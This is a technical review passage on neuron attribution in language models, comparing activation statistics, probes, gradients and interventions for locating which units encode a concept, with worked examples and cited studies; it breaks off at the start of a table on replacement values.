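# Disagreement among attribution methods about which units encode a concept

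## What it means for a unit to carry a concept

In neural network research, attribution means working out which parts of a trained network are responsible for a behavior or piece of knowledge. The target is usually a concept, such as French, the plural, insults, or the capital of Ireland. The parts, or units, range from a single weight to a whole attention head. An attribution method scores every unit for the concept, and people then treat the highest-scoring units as the place where the concept is encoded.

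Researchers often look for the units that carry a concept in order to remove them. *NEAT* (2025) presents a method for finding "concept neurons" in language models, then switches them off to study the effect on hate speech and bias. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, are also concerned with privacy. A model can reproduce someone's contact details from its training text, and an engineer who knew which components were responsible could modify only those.

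Suppose an engineer wants to remove a concept from a model by deleting the neurons that encode it, and uses two methods to find them. One compares each neuron's average activation on texts with and without the concept. The other switches neurons off and measures how the output changes. Each method produces a list of fifty neurons, and the lists have perhaps a dozen in common. Deleting every neuron on either list may damage the rest of the model, while deleting only the shared dozen may leave the concept in place. To decide which list to trust, the engineer first has to know what it means for a neuron to be on each one.

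### The units a transformer offers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, adds the result of processing each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, name this additive structure as a main reason transformers suit this kind of analysis. A researcher can remove one contribution from the sum and see what changes.

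The feed-forward layer supplies most of the units that people score. If x is the vector that enters it, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output, leaving out constant terms, as

o = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each i is one neuron. The key vector kᵢ holds the weights that multiply the input, f is a simple nonlinear function (in many older models it sets negative numbers to zero), and the resulting number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The value vector vᵢ holds the weights that carry this activation back into the residual stream. Activations change with every token, while the two weight vectors stay fixed after training. This report calls each of these vectors a "weight row", though it may be a row or a column of the weight matrix depending on how the code stores it. The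 small version of GPT2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so it has 36,864 value vectors of 768 numbers each. Llama-3.1-8B, which many recent studies use, has 14,336 neurons in every layer.

Many current models add a gate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) explains that this keeps the sum but changes the activation to mᵢ = (x · gᵢ) × Swish(x · kᵢ), where gᵢ is a further weight vector and Swish is a smoothed version of the function that cuts off negative numbers. This matters for scoring because a gated activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to its value vector.

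Geva and colleagues also derived what a single term does to the prediction. Read a next-token prediction straight off the residual stream at that layer, and adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies a token's probability, before normalisation, by exp(mᵢ e · vᵢ), where e is the token's output embedding. A value vector therefore ranks the whole vocabulary by itself, whatever the input. One of GPT2's puts *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi* near the top. Graduate students who inspected the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT2 value vectors could match 37 percent of those tokens to some concept, against 16 percent for random vectors. The signal is real, then, though most of the top tokens fitted nothing the annotators could name. (Geva and colleagues think this an undercount, since the task is hard for people.)

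Papers use "neuron" for components of different vectors, so a list of neurons is hard to interpret without knowing which vector they belong to. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that preserve Llama-3.1-8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is set to its average value. Sets built from components of the hidden vector m were about 100 times smaller than sets built from components of the output o. They attribute the difference to f acting on each component of m separately, which gives the individual components a role of their own, while nothing in the architecture singles out the axes of o.

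An attention head is a much larger unit. At position t it adds Σₛ Aₜₛ W hₛ to the residual stream, where hₛ is the vector at position s, Aₜₛ is the head's attention weight on that position, and W is the product of two of the head's weight matrices. To ablate the head, a researcher removes or replaces this whole sum.

Unlike all of these, learned features are not ready-made parts of the model. Researchers obtain them by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, on a finished model's activations. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector h as b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a feature's direction and zⱼ is its strength. Apart from b, this has the same form as the feed-forward sum. A penalty or a hard limit keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. The approximation is imperfect. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B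 accounted for 59 percent of the variance in the activations. The features also depend on the training run, and Barez and colleagues report that a new random seed often leaves fewer than half of them the same. A ranking of features therefore holds only for one autoencoder, because another for the same layer may not contain the same candidates.

### From a concept to a ranking

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, including concepts that humans have no name for. A method that scores units for a given concept needs a more concrete definition. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept C as a set of labelled words in their contexts, such as the place names *Rome* and *Paris*, and contrasts them with all the other words in the corpus. A fact is usually represented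 by a prompt and its answer. An attribution method is then any function R(n, C) that assigns a number to unit n. Researchers rank the units by this number and call the top k "the neurons for C".

The labels define the concept, so if every French example comes from an encyclopaedia, the scores are for French encyclopaedia prose. Ranking units by score always produces a top k, even when no small group of units carries the concept. The researcher chooses k. Fan and colleagues compare lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, while Chang and colleagues take a fixed percentage of each layer.

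Four families of method supply the function R:

- Activation statistics compare a unit's values on inputs that have the concept with its values on inputs that lack it.
- Probes are small classifiers that learn to predict the concept from many units at once, and their weights then serve as scores.
- Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the model's output with respect to a unit to estimate how much a change in that unit would move the output.
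- Causal interventions actually change the unit, to zero, an average or its value on another input, and measure what happens.

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line, a result that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites as early evidence that one neuron can carry meaningful information. By 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues were ranking neurons by the weights of a probe. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each key vector matches a pattern in the input and each value vector holds the tokens likely to follow. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", whose amplification makes a model more likely to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". The same year, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which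 corrupts a prompt and restores one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. These techniques are still used, often as baselines, but the idea that any one of them simply finds where a concept is located has not held up well.

### Five claims behind the word "encode"

Attribution methods disagree partly because "encode" has several meanings. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes between states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. For someone about to edit a network, "unit n encodes concept C" can mean at least five different things.

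Saying that a unit carries a concept C can mean that the unit responds to C. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses this sense when it counts a neuron as a language neuron if its activations on different clusters of languages hardly overlap. Such a response is a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. Baker and colleagues remark that on the loosest reading of "represents", a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

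A stronger claim is that C can be decoded from the unit, alone or together with others. Baker and colleagues mention an image network that had learned only to sort objects into categories. A linear probe can decode an object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output, even though the sorting task doesn't require the network to report pose. A unit can also help a probe decode C without responding to C. For example, a unit that carries only noise can get a large probe weight if subtracting its activity removes noise from a neighbour's signal.

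Another claim is that the model uses the unit for C, so that changing the unit changes what the model does about C. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports two neurons in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that suppress the word *fraction*. After a prompt ending "we could conceivably give", removing the pair raised the probability of *fractions* from 0.21 to 0.74. The model uses these neurons for the word even though they suppress it, and a search restricted to neurons that promote the word would miss them.

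Necessity and sufficiency are stronger conditions than having some effect. The best example from the same study is a group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, that makes the model continue *an* with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in *an* and measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new predictions agree. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them, together with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference, so the effect is specific to the group. Sufficiency was tested only with attention and the feed-forward layers elsewhere in the model still running.

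Finally, the claim may be that the unit's weights store knowledge of C. Chang and colleagues ensured this by design. For each of 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, too late to appear in their models' training data, they trained a fresh copy of the model in which only a small random selection of value vectors could change. Whatever the copy learned of the sentence was therefore stored in those vectors. The frozen weights still have to produce the right activations for the trained vectors to have any effect, so other units will respond to the sentence and matter for its recall without storing it.

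Barez and colleagues include two of these claims in their definition of a feature, which must both predict the concept and affect behaviour related to it. Most methods, used alone, test less than this. Activation statistics measure response, probes measure decodability, and interventions measure use, which gradients only estimate. None of the four measures storage directly. The engineer's two lists may therefore differ because they answer different questions, and both may be correct.

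### Shared units and spare units

Even with the question fixed, a concept may not correspond to a clean list of units. A neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for two or more distinct concepts and if changing it affects behaviour related to each. Ablating such a neuron to delete one concept therefore also damages the others. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. This suggests that polysemanticity may be common, although some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

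Superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then varies with all three concepts, and the second's with two. Projecting onto the first direction gives 1 for its own concept and −0.5 for either of the others, an error that is tolerable as long as the concepts rarely occur together. In such a network, no set of neurons encodes only one concept. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

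Researchers disagree about how far this defeats neuron-level rankings. Using a better gradient-based score, Arora and colleagues reproduced the verb-agreement behaviour almost perfectly with about 200 neurons, as few units as with sparse autoencoder features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) takes a middle position. It builds features from neurons that fire together and finds that the same combinations of neurons recur in related features. Shilov and colleagues' evidence is more limited. Their groups of at most 128 neurons account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. Small sets of neurons clearly carry some behaviours, including grammar and stock phrases. Failing to find a group for the remaining prompts does not show that none exists.

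Redundancy causes the opposite difficulty, because several units, or several sets of units, can each do the same job. The six *an* neurons are an example. Shilov and colleagues removed them in every combination, having already removed all the other feed-forward neurons in their layers except the four general-purpose ones. Keeping just one of the six, in layer 14, brings the mean divergence down from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing only that neuron, or only one of the other five, barely changes the divergence, which stays between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the layer-14 neuron together with one from layer 5 raises it to 0.65, and removing a third, from layer 12, raises it to 2.20. A method that ablated these neurons one at a time would score each of them near zero, although the model needs the group.

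Fan and colleagues conclude that different sets of neurons can generally learn the same concept, and that a ranking therefore has no single correct answer to match. Two lists with little overlap could then both be good. This needs to be checked in each case, because redundancy varies a great deal within one model. In a group of seven neurons that lets Llama-3.1-8B copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

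## Ranking units by how they respond: activation statistics and probes

Activation statistics and probes start from the same data. A researcher runs labelled text through the model and records the activations in a table with one row per word and one column per neuron. An activation statistic summarises each column separately, while a probe learns from all the columns together. Both methods are easy to run because neither requires changing the model.

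### Comparing average activations

The simplest score is a difference of means. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it Probeless because it needs no classifier. For each value z of an attribute (past or present, say, for tense), they average the activation vectors of all words with that value, which gives a mean vector q(z). The scores are

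r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over all pairs of values

and sorting r gives the ranking. The cost is one pass over the data, an average and a sort. Fan and colleagues write the score without the absolute value, as R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ), where μ is the neuron's mean activation and Ĉ stands for the words outside the concept. This small change can move a neuron from one end of the list to the other. If a neuron's average drops from 2 to −1 when the concept is present, it scores 3 in the first version and −3 in the second.

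Probeless treats raw differences as comparable across neurons, although some neurons vary far more than others. A difference of 0.5 is five standard deviations for a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.05 standard deviations for a neuron with a standard deviation of 10. To account for this, *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ranks neurons by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. It searches for neurons that separate original prose from AI-written prose, and keeps the top 500 of 98,304.

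Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, shows how much a ranking of neurons depends on the way activations are scaled. The paper studies how the 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, respond to elements of Python such as the *for* loop. Wilam first divides each activation by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code, measured separately for 20 kinds of position in a prompt. For the *for* loop, Wilam then takes each neuron's mean on prompts with a real loop and subtracts its mean on prompts where the word *for* appears in some other role, such as inside a comment. With a coarser measure of spread, the top 5 percent of neurons share a median of only 73 to 87 percent of their members with the original list across concepts.

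Wilam also generated a second batch of prompts from the same recipe. For the *for* loop, the lists from the two batches shared 87 percent of their neurons. The method and the concept were the same both times, so any comparison between two methods has to allow for this kind of noise.

### Thresholds and whole distributions

A neuron can respond to a concept without any change in its mean activation. If its activation stays near 0 on other words but goes to +3 on half the concept's words and −3 on the other half, Probeless gives it a score of about zero. Other statistics use more than the mean.

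In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas used intersection over union (IoU) to describe single neurons by logical combinations of concepts, and Fan and colleagues turned the score into a ranking. They choose a threshold δ, mark the words on which the neuron's activation exceeds it, and compute

R(n, C) = (words above δ that belong to C) / (words that are above δ, belong to C, or both)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 words are place names, and a neuron exceeds δ on 90 words, 60 of them place names. Its IoU score is 60/130, or 0.46. The score depends on how common the concept is in the sample. Fan and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In such a sample, a neuron that exceeds δ on every word scores 0.5, while one that exceeds δ on 40 percent of the place names and on no other words scores 0.4. Fan and colleagues suspect that IoU selects some neurons that stay above the threshold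 whatever the word is. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, objects that IoU relates a neuron only to the input, so the neuron's effect on the output remains unclear. This objection applies to every score in this family.

Average precision scores a neuron without needing an activation threshold. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used it to find neurons for 200 word senses in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. They sort all the sentences by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest. For each sentence that contains the concept, they compute the fraction of sentences up to that point that contain it, and the score is the average of these fractions. The score is 1 if every sentence with the concept comes before every sentence without it. A random order scores roughly the proportion of positive sentences, which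 is about 0.09 for a sense with 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples but 0.5 for one with 1,000 of each. Scores for different senses are therefore not directly comparable. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the same score but represents a sentence by the neuron's value at the final token, whereas Riemenschneider and Frank use its maximum over the sentence. A neuron that reacts briefly to a word in mid-sentence can therefore rank high when the maximum is used and low when the final token is used.

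Work on language-specific neurons has moved from counting activations to comparing their whole distributions. In 2024 Tianyi Tang and colleagues proposed language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, they compute the fraction of tokens in each language on which its activation is positive, divide these fractions by their sum, and take the entropy of the result. They treat neurons with low entropy as language-specific. With seven languages, the entropy is 0 for a neuron that is positive in only one language and log 7, about 1.95, for a neuron that is positive equally often in all of them. LAPE's weakness is that it ignores the size of positive activations. A neuron that is positive on every token gets 1.95 even if its English values are all far larger than its values in the other languages.

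*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces the count with a four-step comparison:

1. For each language, build a histogram of the neuron's activations, with 400 bins that cover three standard deviations either side of the mean.
2. For each pair of languages, compute the area that the two distributions share, S = ∫ min(p(v), p′(v)) dv, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never meet.
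3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
4. If that largest overlap is below a threshold τ, select the neuron and assign it to the smaller group.

For seven languages, this requires 2,800 bin counts per neuron, or about 1.3 billion in total for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas LAPE needs only seven fractions per neuron. It still takes only one pass over the text.

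The two scores select rather different neurons. The researchers replaced the selected neurons' activations with their average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text in the target language. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the 1,983 neurons that only the new method selected raised the loss by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.103 for the 3,598 that only LAPE selected. Most of the new method's English neurons (63 to 72 percent) have a negative average activation on English text, so a count of positive activations cannot identify them. Patching the new method's English neurons switched the output from English to another language in 75 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for LAPE's. For switches into English, LAPE's neurons succeeded more often, in 97 percent of cases compared with 71 percent.

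A score that favours widely separated distributions also favours neurons whose activations shift a lot under this kind of patching, and a large enough shift might raise the loss whichever neurons are patched. The researchers tested this by shifting random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the method's full set, so the size of the shift does not explain the result.

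### Linear probes and their penalties

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, set the pattern for ranking neurons with a probe. They recorded the hidden states of recurrent translation and language models on 20,000 sentences and trained a linear classifier to predict a label, such as a part of speech, for each word. If z is the vector of activations and θ the classifier's weights, training minimises

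−Σ log P(label | z) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The score of neuron n for concept C is then |θ_C(n)|, the size of its weight. The λ terms penalize large weights. A probe with only the first term is called a lasso or L1 probe, one with only the second is a ridge or L2 probe, and one with both is an elastic net. The same approach works for attention heads if the probe reads a head's output, and researchers have used it to look for heads related to truthfulness.

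Researchers who rank neurons by probe weight assume that a large weight marks an important neuron. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, doubted this, because weights also depend on the neurons' variance, the correlations between them and the regularisation penalty. A neuron whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to make the same contribution, so the ranking partly reflects the neurons' scales unless researchers standardise the activations first.

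When neurons are correlated, the probe's penalty affects how it divides weight among them. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on their shared signal. Any split into s and 1 − s gives the same predictions. The L1 penalty is s + (1 − s) = 1 for every split, so it does not favour any of them. The L2 penalty is s² + (1 − s)², which is 1 if one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so L2 spreads the weight evenly. Real neurons are never exactly identical, and under L1 the neuron with the slightly stronger signal tends to get all the weight because it needs less to give the same predictions. Which neuron that is may change with another sample of text.

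Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved the general result for linear regression. When two variables have weights of the same sign, the elastic net keeps the difference between the weights, relative to the size of the data, below √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the variables. For a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 0.14/λ₂, and it shrinks to zero as the variables become identical. L1 alone has no such limit. It also gives nonzero weights to no more variables than there are examples, so in a regression with 200 labelled words and 14,336 neurons, at least 14,136 neurons would tie at zero.

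The choice between an L1 and an L2 penalty can change how a probe ranks neurons. Suppose five neurons carry copies of one signal, which needs a total weight of 1, and a sixth carries a separate signal that needs 0.4. Ignoring the general shrinkage that both penalties cause, L1 gives one copy a weight of 1, the sixth neuron 0.4 and the other four copies 0. L2 gives each copy 0.2 and the sixth neuron 0.4, so the sixth neuron now ranks first, even though the activations, labels and predictions are the same. An engineer who deletes the top two neurons on the L1 list leaves four copies of the main signal in the model.

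Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net as a compromise, and they acknowledge that the penalties directly control the final ranking. Accuracy gives little help in setting them. On English part-of-speech tags, their probe was 94.0 percent accurate with no penalty and 93.4 percent with the value they adopted, 0.00001 for both. Fan and colleagues set both to 0.01. (The numbers are only roughly comparable, since the effect of a penalty depends on how the code scales the rest of the loss.)

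### The greedy Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rank neurons by adding them one at a time, each time choosing the neuron that most improves a probe's predictions when combined with those already chosen. An ordinary probe would have to be retrained for every candidate, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would take about 38,400 training runs.

They avoid this by assuming that the activation vectors h of words with label v follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

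p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵥ′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

A Gaussian fitted to all 768 neurons also gives the Gaussian over any subset of them, which uses only the relevant entries of μᵥ and the relevant rows and columns of Σᵥ. One fit therefore supplies a probe for every subset. The search scores each neuron alone on held-out words, keeps the best, scores every pair that includes it, and continues adding one neuron at a time. An exact copy of a chosen neuron adds nothing, so the search skips it, much as an L1 probe does.

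The search is greedy, so it can miss the best pair if that pair does not include the best single neuron. The covariance matrix for each label also grows quickly with the number of neurons, from about 295,000 distinct entries for 768 neurons to 103 million for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

Across 36 languages, the Gaussian probe needed about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions to capture most of the information it could find about a grammatical attribute, and about 10 for fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector. But its Gaussian assumption often fails. The probe's estimate of the information about a label began to fall after a certain number of neurons had been added, even though extra neurons can never reduce the information available. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports the same decline. In its comparison, the Gaussian probe tended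 to do better with few dimensions, while the paper's own probes, which learn to work with any subset, did far better with many.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

The usual test of a ranking is to train a probe on the top k neurons alone and report its accuracy. An accurate probe may be reading the concept from the activations, but it may instead have learned the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to distinguish these cases. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control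 task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. The difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy alone makes the two probes look equally good. Selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a concept is encoded. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

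Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the control task is unlike natural language and pure memorising is the best strategy for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that did well on random tags (74.5 percent) and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe and not from the activations.

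A control is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position leaves position as the only useful signal. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

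Fan and colleagues checked rankings more directly by training a classifier on neurons chosen at random from BERT. Half the examples were positive, so guessing would score 0.5. On part-of-speech tags, 30 random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81 and 100 gave 0.92. The top 100 neurons from Probeless gave 0.96, and those from the ridge probe gave 0.98. Fan and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the random neurons to memorising, but most neurons may also contain part-of-speech information. Either way, an accuracy of 0.92 with 100 neurons is no evidence that a ranking is better than random selection. The ridge probe's lead over Probeless is also suspect, because the test uses a linear classifier and so favours rankings from linear classifiers.

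Probe accuracy on newer models leaves even less room for a difference to appear. In Wilam's experiments, median accuracy on OpenCoder was at least 0.998 at every trained checkpoint tested. Probes on the feed-forward neurons already scored 0.80 at random initialization.

### When a bad ranking beats a good one

Antverg and Belinkov examined the use of a single probe to both rank neurons and evaluate the ranking. They studied two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, treating the 768 components of a layer's output as the neurons. They tested 156 configurations per model, covering nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, and three layers (2, 7 and 12). Not every attribute was available in every language. They ranked the neurons with a linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless, then added the reverse of each ranking and a random order. They gave up to 150 of the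 top neurons from each of the seven rankings to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

All three rankings were informative. A given classifier generally did better with neurons from the top of a list than with random ones, and better with random ones than with neurons from the bottom. In almost half the configurations, this order also held across classifiers. The rest showed what Antverg and Belinkov call the first pitfall, confusing probe quality with ranking quality. In one group, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its best neurons. In another, the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian.

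Both patterns come from the classifiers. Once the neuron sets were large enough, the Gaussian classifier was less selective in every configuration, which suggests that it memorises words. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where pronouns and other small closed classes make up much of the data. Where the activations are far from Gaussian, the classifier's accuracy fell as neurons were added, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For small sets, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. A fair comparison therefore has to test every ranking with the same classifier, and preferably repeat the test with others.

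### Encoded but not used

The second pitfall is to assume that the model uses whatever a probe can read. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and checked which word the model then predicted. In most configurations, they could set surprisingly many neurons to zero without affecting the output: about 400 of the 768 in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. With 600 to 700 set to zero, the model mostly produced punctuation.

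They had more success with what they call translation, which pushes the neurons from one attribute value z towards another, z′:

h ← h + α (q(z′) − q(z))

Translation shifts only the top k neurons, and α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked to 0 for the lowest of them. It succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different attribute value, such as *made* instead of *makes* when the attribute is tense. Translating the top 50 neurons in layer 2, as ranked by Probeless, changed the gender of 37 percent of Spanish words and made 49 percent of all predictions wrong. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed no genders and made 1 percent of predictions wrong.

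The table shows the success rate in the last layer of M-BERT at the point where adding neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
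| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Over all three layers, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of 24 cases, although it had usually done worse than the other two in the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for small sets in those tests, was generally the worst here. The result was closer on XLM-R, where Probeless led in 11 cases and the linear probe in 8, with 5 ties. Probeless mostly led again in models trained on a single language, but for French tense its neurons changed only 9 to 13 percent of words, while the linear probe's changed 17 to 36 percent.

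These results show that the best neurons for a probe need not be the best ones for changing the output. They are weaker evidence that Probeless finds the neurons the model uses. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences, so the neurons it selects are moved the most. A control that moved random neurons equally far, like the one in the language-neuron study, would show how much this matters. The model's input also included the word it was predicting, which makes the task closer to copying than to ordinary prediction and may be why zeroing half a layer had so little effect.

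### Choices that change the list

An activation statistic scores each neuron on its own. It can show that a neuron responds to the concept, and it gives similar scores to neurons that carry the same signal, but it misses neurons that are informative only in combination. A probe can show that a set of neurons jointly contains the concept. But the list of neurons it selects is harder to interpret one neuron at a time, since a neuron may be left out only because a similar one is included. Both methods require several decisions that can change the result as much as the choice of method does.

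The negative examples determine what the score measures. Wilam compared *for* with the same word in other roles, which removes neurons that merely detect the word. Using random other words, as Fan and colleagues did, would leave those neurons in. Less obvious differences between the positive and negative prompts can also matter, such as how often other constructs appear in each set. Correcting for this imbalance changed which neurons Wilam's method selected for Python's *with* statement, but not for *for*.

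The choice of neurons depends on the layer and on which vector within it is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate's output is positive about a quarter of the time, and the rate varies between languages. After multiplication by the other branch, the activation is positive about half the time in every language, which leaves almost no difference between languages for LAPE to measure. When the researchers selected neurons using this product instead of the gate's output, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, but only from 274 to 194 for the method that compares distributions.

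Thresholds and penalties have no natural values either, and probe accuracy barely changes across the range of penalties people use. The scores also don't determine k, the number of units to select. *Atomic Literary Styling* selects half a percent of the model's neurons, while Wilam selects 5 percent, or 7,373. For 14 of the 16 Python constructs tested, zeroing Wilam's set at the end of pretraining hurt prediction more than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average.

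## Ranking units by their effect on the output: gradients and interventions

Activation statistics and probes need only a model's activations and some labels. Interventions and gradient-based methods also need a single number, L, that summarises the model's output for a prompt, such as the probability it gave to "Dublin".

### Choosing the number to explain

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) measures each unit's effect on the probability of the correct answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the answer's negative log-probability instead. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing these methods, uses the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities.

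The choice of output metric can decide whether a unit counts as important. Suppose a model's only possible outputs are *Paris*, *Rome* and *the*, with logits of 2, 0 and 2, and a unit then adds 2 to the logits of both cities. The unit raises the probability of *Paris* from 0.47 to 0.79, but the logit difference between *Paris* and *Rome* stays at 2. It makes the model more likely to name a city without affecting which city it favours. Mueller and colleagues accept that no metric is perfect, because the metric partly defines the task. Kramár and colleagues add that a logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, which may be arbitrary when a prompt has several plausible continuations.

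Some concepts are not expressed by a single token. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turn questions with long answers into multiple choice, so that L is the probability of the right letter. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, measure refusal with a margin between logits at the last position of the prompt.

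The ranking also depends on whether effects are averaged with their signs or as absolute values. A unit that raises L by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest has an average effect of zero, but an average absolute effect of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues average absolute effects because they found that positive and negative effects often cancel. An engineer who wants only the units that promote a concept would keep the sign.

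### What to put in the unit's place

An intervention on unit n replaces its value with some other value v, and its score is

I(n) = L(prompt, with n set to v) − L(prompt)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a prompt about France, 5 on a matched prompt about Italy, and 4 on average over ordinary text. Suppose also that L falls by 1 each time the activation falls by 1.

| Replacement value | Question it answers | Change in L |
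|---|---|---|
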